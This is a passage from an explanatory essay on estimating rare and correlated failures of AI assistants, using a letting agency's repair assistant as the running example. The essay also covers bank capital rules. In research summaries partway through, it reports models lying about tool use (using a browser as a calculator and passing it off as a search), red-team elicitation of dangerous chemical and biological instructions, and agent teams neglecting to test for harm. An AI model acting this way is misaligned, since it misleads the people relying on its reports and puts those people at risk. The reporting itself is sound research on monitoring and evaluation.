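The same happens with every such pair. If *s* is the severity, the true risk is *s*(0.75 − *s*), which rises to a peak at *s* = 0.375 and then falls. It equals 0.125 at *s* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.5. The "low" hazards all lie between those two points, so their risk is 0.125 or more, while the "medium" hazards all lie outside them and have a lower risk. Someone who uses the matrix to choose the more dangerous of a "medium" and a "low" hazard will therefore always be wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

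The proof holds only if likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. If the two were unrelated and hazards were spread evenly over the square, the same matrix would rank a "medium" and a "low" hazard correctly about 83% of the time. Even then, ranking errors would be possible, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) notes in its explanation of the proof. Vatanpour and her co-authors expect a negative correlation in many, if not most, situations where people use matrices, because organisations have already worked to make the worst hazards rare.

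The researchers then looked for the problem in real data on a dozen infections that a blood transfusion could pass on in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), since common viruses such as Epstein-Barr are mostly mild and HIV was very rare among donors. Even so, the infections that the matrix rated "medium" carried more risk than those it rated "low". A reversal appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical hazards that followed the trend in the data. The "low" category was also very broad, with its largest risk 1,000 times its smallest. Cox's result therefore shows that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

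Vatanpour and colleagues want to keep matrices. They argue that building one can prompt a useful discussion among staff about what might go wrong and how ready they are, provided that the result is only one input to the decision. This is plausible, and it resembles the case for short templates as reminders. But staff can have that discussion without multiplying two ratings, and Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

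A logarithmic scale would help with ranking. If each step in likelihood or impact stands for a tenfold increase, the assessor can add the ratings instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Catastrophes with probabilities of 4% and one in a million would then be four or five points apart. However, the assessor would have to know which probability was closer to the truth, and a trial run is unlikely to show that.

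### What a clean trial run proves

Suppose the owner tries the assistant for 30 days while her staff check every message, and they find no misread gas leaks among 3,000 messages. If the true chance of this failure is *p* per message, the chance of *n* messages without one is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

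(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 messages, the 95% upper bound is one failure in 1,000 messages, or about 36 misread gas leaks a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. An assistant that misreads one gas leak in 10,000 messages would get through the 30 days without a mistake 74% of the time.

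Longer trials soon become impractical. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the owner would need 300 clean days, and to bring it down to one in a million she would need 82 years. Researchers with fast computers run into the same limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on school maths problems with evaluations equivalent to a million attempts. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound was still 5.3 per million. (The figure is above 3 because it corresponds to a stricter standard, of 99.5%.)

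The owner can do better by testing the assistant on gas reports directly. If one message in 100 reports a possible gas leak, her 30-day trial contained only about 30 relevant cases. Running 300 old gas reports through the assistant might take an afternoon. If it files all of them correctly, the upper bound on misfiled gas reports is 1% of those reports, or one in 10,000 messages overall. She would need 300 days of operation without such an error to get the same bound.

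This shortcut works only if the old reports resemble future ones. If she finds them by searching for the word "gas", she will miss the tenant who complained of a smell of rotten eggs, and that may be the kind of message the assistant gets wrong. The rule of three also assumes independent trials, so 300 near-copies of one message are much weaker evidence than 300 different ones. Zhao separates testing to find faults, which deliberately uses difficult cases, from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. A supplier that has fixed 100 faults hasn't necessarily made its product much more reliable. In a study of IBM software that Zhao cites, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on average. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

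### Learning from months without trouble

Few owners will calculate an upper bound. They are more likely to notice that three months have passed without an accident. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared people who learn about a risk in this way with people who read the odds. One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among participants who read these numbers, 36% took the gamble. Others could learn about the options only by pressing two buttons, each of which showed a sample outcome, as often as they liked, and 72% of them took the gamble.

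People stop sampling early, which explains much of this. The typical participant pressed the buttons only about 15 times. Someone who sampled the gamble seven times had a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and would then reasonably have concluded that the gamble could not lose.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) reviewed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They confirmed the gap and found that small samples were its largest cause. It shrank but did not disappear when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability predicted. Its size also depended on the kind of choice. Most of the choices were gambles for small stakes, and a landlord's agent considering a gas hazard may be more careful than a student playing for points.

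On the other hand, she gets much worse feedback than the students did. There is a 40% chance that the assistant won't misread any gas leaks in its first 13 weeks, and if it does misread one, she will probably never find out, because most such errors do no visible harm. A form can partly make up for this by describing the risk in words, such as "Expect three or four misread gas leaks a year", instead of only giving it a score of 5 out of 25. Participants in these experiments took that kind of description more seriously.

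### Texas City and the wrong safety record

Organisations with far more data than a letting agency make a similar mistake when they measure frequent harms. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and its vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP had paid close attention to personal safety, which means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and similar injuries, but much less to process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. After the disaster, a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined BP's five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.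 The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, agreed that the low injury rate at Texas City had been misleading.

The injury rate was a sensible measure of injuries but a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because the two had different causes. Gloves and handrails don't stop a tower from overfilling. Earlier problems with the equipment were better warnings. The Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reported eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack, and found that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most previous start-ups.

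A monthly count of the assistant's mistakes could mislead the letting agency in the same way. Suppose in one year the assistant double-books 300 plumbers and misreads four gas leaks. After an update, it double-books 150 plumbers and misreads eight gas leaks. Total errors fall from 304 to 158, so the assistant appears much better even though the dangerous errors have doubled. The UK toolkit's advice to monitor technical performance would not prevent this unless somebody counted the dangerous errors separately.

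Frequent errors can still be warning signs of rare ones if both have the same cause. For the agency, the equivalent of a vent stack release is a gas report that the assistant filed as routine before a staff member caught the mistake. Incident databases rarely include such near misses, so the owner would have to log her own.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Developers can test on a much larger scale than the letting agency, and some are trying to estimate failures too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model's replies are partly random. If a tester sends the same message many times, the model may answer well 999 times and badly once. The share of bad answers is that message's "elicitation probability". A message with a probability of 1% looks safe in a single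 test but is riskier than one with a probability of 0.001%, so by measuring these probabilities, a tester can learn about danger before anything has gone wrong.

Jones and his co-authors found that the probability for the worst message grows in a regular way as the number of messages increases. Say that the riskiest 1% of test messages each have at least a 0.1% chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. The negative logarithm of the probability, −ln *p*, has then shrunk by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase:

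| Number of messages | −ln *p* | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

The method converts each message's probability *p* to −ln(−ln *p*), then fits a straight line to the ten riskiest messages. The researchers tested it on attempts to get several versions of the model Claude to give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time.

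A factor of ten is a large error for someone deciding whether to approve a system, though it is much narrower than the range of the UK toolkit's "rare" band. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume future queries will be of the same kinds as the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) proved in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake, but can underestimate it when the test misses an uncommon type of input that the model handles badly. If one in 10,000 tenant messages describes carbon monoxide poisoning, a test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of including none, while the agency has a 97% chance of receiving at least one in a year.

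Other researchers make the rare failure more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then count those answers, giving less weight to the ones the original model was less likely to produce. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating each request. They also show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that may lead to harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

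That method needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies seldom give to outsiders. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long reply, 10% of the neighbouring prompts produce a very long one, and 10% of the next group produce an enormous one, the probability of an enormous reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 queries. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts by stringing together fragments of words, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language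 Models*, also save effort by working in stages, moving their sampling budget towards half-finished replies that seem likely to turn out badly.

To avoid artificial prompts, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as lying about tool use, to forecast how often each will occur after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off, according to the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They expected the model to use a web browser as a calculator while passing this off as a search 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but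 it did so 35 times. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions closely enough.

OpenAI does not expect this method to measure errors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the letting agency would have an error about once in five and a half years, but a supplier with 1,000 similar customers would have one every other day. The simulations also left out conversations that reach the models through other companies' software, which is how the agency's tenants would use a model.

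So the developer of the model can estimate some rare failures, but not those of a repair assistant that another firm has built on top of it. The owner has to get that estimate from the assistant's supplier. She could use her form to ask how many different gas leak reports the supplier has tested on the current version and how many the assistant misfiled. If it misfiled none out of 3,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 reports. With one gas leak report a day, the chance of at least one being misfiled in a year could still be as high as 31%. On the UK scale, this is "possible", and with an impact of 5 it scores 15.

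## Correlated failures across deployments

Suppose the supplier's test results satisfy the owner, and 99 other letting agencies approve assistants on similar evidence. Each agency has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, such as a night when no emergency report reaches a person. These failures could be independent, or they could be correlated, meaning they tend to happen together because they share a cause. In the extreme case, all 100 assistants run on one model and fail only when it does.

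| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agency fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

Every owner would correctly fill in her form the same way in both cases. Each form describes only one deployment, so rewording the seven questions would not reveal a correlation between deployments. Adding up the expected failures across a supplier's customers helped with rare errors, but it doesn't help here because the total is one in both cases.

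The risk of many agencies failing together remains even if the shared model accounts for only part of each agency's risk. If it accounts for a tenth, or 0.1% a year, the chance that ten or more agencies fail is also about 0.1%. That is still more than 10,000 times the chance if failures were independent.

Correlation between failures matters mainly because harm can grow faster than the number of failures. If the harm from each failure just added up, the average harm would be the same with or without correlation. When one agency's system goes down, its neighbours' contractors can help, but when 100 go down on the same freezing night, there are not enough gas engineers. Suppose that ten or more failures in a year cause an extra £10 million of damage. This adds less than £1 a year to the expected harm if failures are independent, and £100,000 if they have one cause.

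### A shared supplier fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its software for Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, and some airlines cancelled flights for days.

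An ordinary software fault, not an AI error, caused the CrowdStrike outage, but firms that rent the same language model could also all fail at once. A hospital that assessed CrowdStrike before the outage could reasonably have judged it a reputable supplier, but the assessment would not have covered how many other organisations would need help on the same morning.

The letting agency would soon notice an outage because its assistant would stop replying. But if the shared model started filing some gas reports as routine, perhaps after an unannounced update, all 100 agencies would carry on as normal because each would have too few cases to notice the change.

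### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm.

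If two firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, the second firm to hire often has to take the algorithm's runner-up. A separate ranking could give it a better hire, because when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgement.

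If the repair assistants at 100 letting agencies rank the local plumbers identically, they will all call the same one first. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine AI agents choosing between services. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether all nine received the same random number or each received a different one, but the groups with different numbers got much better results. A shared warning can cause similar trouble. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road, which left the whole group worse off, while people's choices varied more. A frost warning sent to 100 repair assistants could have the same effect.

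*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures correlated failure among the people about whom algorithms make decisions. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose a town has four letting agencies, and each one's assistant can't understand 5% of tenants. If the errors were independent, about six tenants in a million would have trouble with all four agencies. If the agencies shared one assistant, 5% would, which is 8,000 times as many.

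In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that firms adapt to their own tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. So two suppliers that build on the same model won't necessarily fail the same tenants. However, the models in those experiments were much smaller than the ones behind today's assistants.

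### A second AI as a safeguard

The owner might want a second AI to check every message that the first has filed as routine, and a template could easily credit this as a safeguard. Suppose each AI misses 5% of dangerous messages. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ and each AI has a miss rate of *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

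With ρ = 0.6, the share of gas reports that both AIs miss is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475, or 3.1%, more than 12 times what it would be if their errors were independent. If the agency gets one gas report a day, the first AI alone would miss about 18 a year. An independent checker would catch 95% of those misses, leaving about one a year, but the correlated checker would catch only 38%, leaving about 11.

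A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models on at least some tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judge which of two answers was better. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the average correlation between their errors was 0.60. By the standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), the three judges provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge alone. These judges made far more errors than the AIs in the example, so the correlation may be different for gas reports.

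On another dataset, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones that anyone can download. A weaker checker may therefore be the better choice. If it misses 20% of dangerous messages and its errors have that same 0.07 correlation with the assistant's, about 1.6% of dangerous messages get past both, roughly half as many as with the stronger checker. The weaker checker may also raise more false alarms.

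In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, which Song's records attribute to a Claude model. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by that model. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

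If a form gives credit for having a second AI check the first, the form should include a question about how many of the first AI's own mistakes the checker catches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make. To answer the question, the supplier would need to collect gas reports the assistant had misfiled and run them through the checker.

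### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Its measure accounts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right.

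Voting does little to correct errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate the chance that all of them fail. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, all three could still be wrong together on 25% of questions, or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found that every model got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2%, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

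Other results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked AI agents' work, and the checkers' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding.

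Even a small overlap in failures can make joint failures much more common than they would be if the failures were independent. Suppose two AIs each miss 5% of dangerous messages, and both miss a fifth of the messages that at least one of them misses. Both then miss 1.7% of all dangerous messages, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as independence would predict.

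*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on a baseline the analyst chooses. If some questions are hard for every model, the models will fail on them together without sharing a flaw. With some baselines, the excess agreement almost disappears. This matters for explaining why models agree and deciding whether different training would help. But if a tenant's message is so confusing that both the assistant and its AI checker misread it, the reason matters less to her, because the checker hasn't protected her either way.

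People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is a reason for a template to give a human check more credit than a second AI check, provided the person actually reads the messages.

### The case for one good model

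Variety has disadvantages too. Suppose the 100 agencies could either share a model with a 0.5% yearly chance of failure or use many independent products that each have a 2% chance. Sharing would cut the expected number of failures from 2 a year to 0.5. A regulator could also test one product thoroughly instead of 20 superficially, and a single fix would reach every agency.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They focus on hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without work however many algorithms the employers use. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, and it could combine many judgements. They are more concerned that a shared system will favour familiar kinds of candidate and never get the data that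 would correct its mistakes about the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

The argument about jobs doesn't apply to gas leaks, because one tenant's misread message doesn't help any other tenant in the way that one applicant's rejection leaves a job open for somebody else. These hiring models also have no equivalent of an emergency service that can cope with five calls but not 100. Another of Hedden and Raghavan's objections does apply, which is that the case for variety usually assumes that different algorithms make independent errors. The evidence on language models suggests that this is often false.

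*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off, which it developed for advice to farmers. Let *r*₁ be the expected error of the better model and *r*₂ that of the worse one. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors that one model makes for different users, and λ the weight that society gives to everyone's combined error relative to the errors of individual users. If there are many users and the two models share no errors, some users should switch to the worse model when

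λ > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (2ρ*r*₁).

With ρ = 0.6 and a second model whose error is 20% larger, the threshold is 0.17, so even a modest concern about joint failure justifies some variety. If the second model's error is twice as large, the threshold is 0.83. When the models share errors, the formula subtracts their covariance from ρ*r₁. A covariance of 0.5*r₁ would raise the first threshold from 0.17 to 1, and a slightly larger one would remove the case for variety. Moving half the letting agencies to another company's model is therefore worthwhile only if that model fails on different messages, which somebody would have to test.

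### Several agents on one job

AI systems can also fail as a group without making the same mistake. Suppose the owner adds one agent that books contractors and another that approves their invoices, and fills in a form for each. All three systems might pass, even though none of the forms has a question about who makes sure that an engineer visits the tenant after an urgent gas report.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage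 points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With two less capable models, the gaps were one and five points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

On the sepsis task, the teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, but much less of it on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole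 system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

In that study, all the agents worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each person a separate agent, as might happen if every tenant had an AI to chase repairs. In one simulation, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, which had to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in. One version had a single coordinating agent for all the patients, and another had 17 to 52 agents, each acting for one patient and able to message the others.

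| Model, with each patient's details spread over several calls | One coordinator | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |

The percentages show how often the clinic both saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one. When patients gave all their details in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap shrank to four points. In 80% of the failures with Claude Opus 5, at least one agent had learned all the urgent facts by the end, so lack of information was often not the problem.

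Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. With these simple instructions, the success rate of the Claude Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The instructions suited that clinic, and other simulations needed different remedies. For the letting agency, a form could include a field for the name of the person responsible for each urgent report from the tenant's first message until the repair is finished.

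### Who could detect a shared risk

The assistant's supplier can compare failures across its own customers, but not across its competitors' customers. It may also not want to publicise what it finds. The company that developed the underlying model may serve several competing suppliers without knowing which requests concern gas leaks. Insurers have a strong reason to ask which model each client uses, because they lose most when many clients claim at once. But they hear about a failure only if somebody makes a claim, and most misread gas reports do no harm. A housing regulator could require answers from every letting agency, but it wouldn't know that the local clinic relied on the same model.

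To detect correlated failures, an organization has to combine reports from many deployments, and the reports have to identify the systems used. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof by Bara that someone who sees only the reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from copies of a single source. If 100 agencies write "a second AI checks every message", nobody can tell from those words whether the agencies have 100 separate safeguards or share one.

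A short template could collect most of what such a body needs:

| What to report | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The supplier, the underlying model and its version | Many deployments that depend on one model |
| The model behind any AI checker | A safeguard that may share the assistant's blind spots |
| The fallback if the assistant stops, by name | Many deployments that depend on one backup |
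| Serious failures and near misses, with dates | Failures that happen together |

A template needs to record the underlying model as well as the supplier's name, because several suppliers may use the same model. One common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, so a market split equally among three suppliers scores 0.33. If all three rent the same model, the score by model is 1. Many owners won't know which model their system uses, and it may change without notice, so it would be more efficient for each supplier to report it once for all its customers. Banks in the EU already have to keep registers of their technology suppliers.

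The body could then test whether different products fail on the same messages. Suppose it sends 300 old gas reports through two assistants that each misfile 5% of them. The assistants should misfile about one report in common if their errors are independent, and about nine if the correlation is 0.6. The body could run this test without waiting for accidents, and the results would show whether switching half of the agencies to the second product would reduce the risk of a joint failure.

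The supplier can't report the fallback, because only the owner knows what her staff will do when the assistant stops working. Suppose she writes that calls will go to an out-of-hours call centre. That works for one agency, but if the other 99 have named the same call centre and it has staff for only ten, most of the tenants will get no reply on the night the model fails. Once the body has compared the forms, it can warn her, and she can have urgent calls sent to her own phone.

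## Simple limits that do not depend on predicting the failure

Specialists can estimate the risk of some rare failures, and a central body could look for causes that many deployments share. The owner of the letting agency can do neither, and it is fair to doubt whether anyone can do them well. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), written by two Bank of England officials after the financial crisis of 2007–08, raised a similar doubt about banking. It argued that when nobody knows the probabilities, regulators need simpler rules rather than more elaborate models. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. If the argument carries over to AI, then tail estimates and correlation tests are the wrong approach.

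### A plain ratio against a weighted one

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by a smaller figure, in which supposedly safe assets count for less than their full value.

Suppose a bank has £100 of assets and £4 of capital, so its leverage ratio is 4%. If the bank uses models to class £80 of the assets as safe and counts them at a fifth of their value, its risk-weighted assets are £36 and its capital is 11% of that. A 5% loss on the "safe" assets would still wipe out its capital, although the higher ratio makes the bank look well protected.

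The international rules behind these ratios, known as the Basel accords, grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters, which the bank typically fits to at most 20 to 30 years of data. Fitting flexible models to such small samples can produce high variance, which makes them predict badly. In their simulation of share prices, the correct model needed more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to beat a much simpler one.

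They then tested the two ratios on about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of these went into resolution or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the failed banks' leverage ratios averaged 1.2 percentage points lower.

*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) reports a fuller version of the same research, so the two results are not independent. Its sample has 116 banks in 25 countries, and 42 of the banks failed. For each of 11 measures, the researchers found the cut-off with the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate. The gap was 39 percentage points for the leverage ratio, about 22 for the risk-weighted ratio, and only about 14 for the net stable funding ratio, an elaborate measure that weights each type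 of funding by how stable it is and each type of asset by how easy it is to sell.

They also built a fast-and-frugal tree with four questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is its stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Does it have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which is money from markets and other institutions that can leave quickly? If so, pass it.
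4. Are its retail loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, flag it. If not, pass it.

| Rule | Failed banks flagged (hits) | Surviving banks flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Four-question tree | 82% | 50% |
| The same tree without question 3 | 87% | 63% |

The tree flags the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%, although its other figures looked healthy. It passes the American bank Wachovia, which failed partly because of its subprime mortgages, a subject that none of the questions covers.

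These percentages come from the same banks that were used to set the cut-offs. When Aikman and colleagues built trees on 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, the trees did about as well as logistic regression. *Re-thinking Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* cites the study as showing that a tree outperformed regression, which overstates the result. Matching a regression with four yes/no questions is still a good result, and it takes account of the cases that ended well, which the avalanche card's percentages do not.

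### One crisis and a moving target

All 42 failures happened in the same crisis and were strongly correlated, so they are much weaker evidence than 42 independent failures would be. Testing a rule on banks that weren't used to build it shows that it works for other banks in 2008, but not that it would work in a crisis with a different cause.

Which ratio better predicts failure also depends on the sample. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor and the leverage ratio was not, the reverse of their main result. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

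One explanation is that small banks are simpler, so models of their risks work better. Another is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) examined the second explanation using data on 76 large banks. In North America, where regulators had limited leverage before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor. In other regions, where regulators had set limits on the risk-weighted ratio instead, the leverage ratio was better. This fits Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target, though Buckmann and colleagues note that the regions may also have faced different risks.

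Banks do respond to a flat cap by taking more risk. If £100 of government bonds and £100 of risky bonds need the same capital, a bank at its limit can earn more by holding the risky ones. Morgan, Choi and Holcomb found that American banks subject to a new leverage rule moved into riskier securities almost as soon as regulators finalised it in 2014, four years before it took effect. The shift did not show up in loans, where one might have expected it, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2020).

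But overall bank risk did not rise, because the banks that the rule constrained most also built up much more capital. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, reach a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which the extra capital more than offsets the extra risk-taking. A less obvious danger is that a cap could make failures more correlated. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2014), in *Does a leverage ratio requirement increase bank stability?*, show that it may lead cautious banks to add high-risk loans, which makes banks' portfolios more alike. They still favour a much higher minimum leverage ratio than the one then planned.

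### Predicting a failure and limiting its damage

Much of this dispute disappears once we separate two uses of the leverage ratio. One is to predict which banks are likely to fail, which requires the ratio to be a valid cue. The other is to set a limit, so that every bank must hold enough capital to absorb a certain loss. A bank with £7 of capital for every £100 of assets can lose £6 and survive, whether the loss comes from mortgages, shipping or fraud.

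Suppose a deployment fails with probability *p* and would then do harm *L*, but a limit stops the harm at *c*. The expected harm is at most

*p* × *c*,

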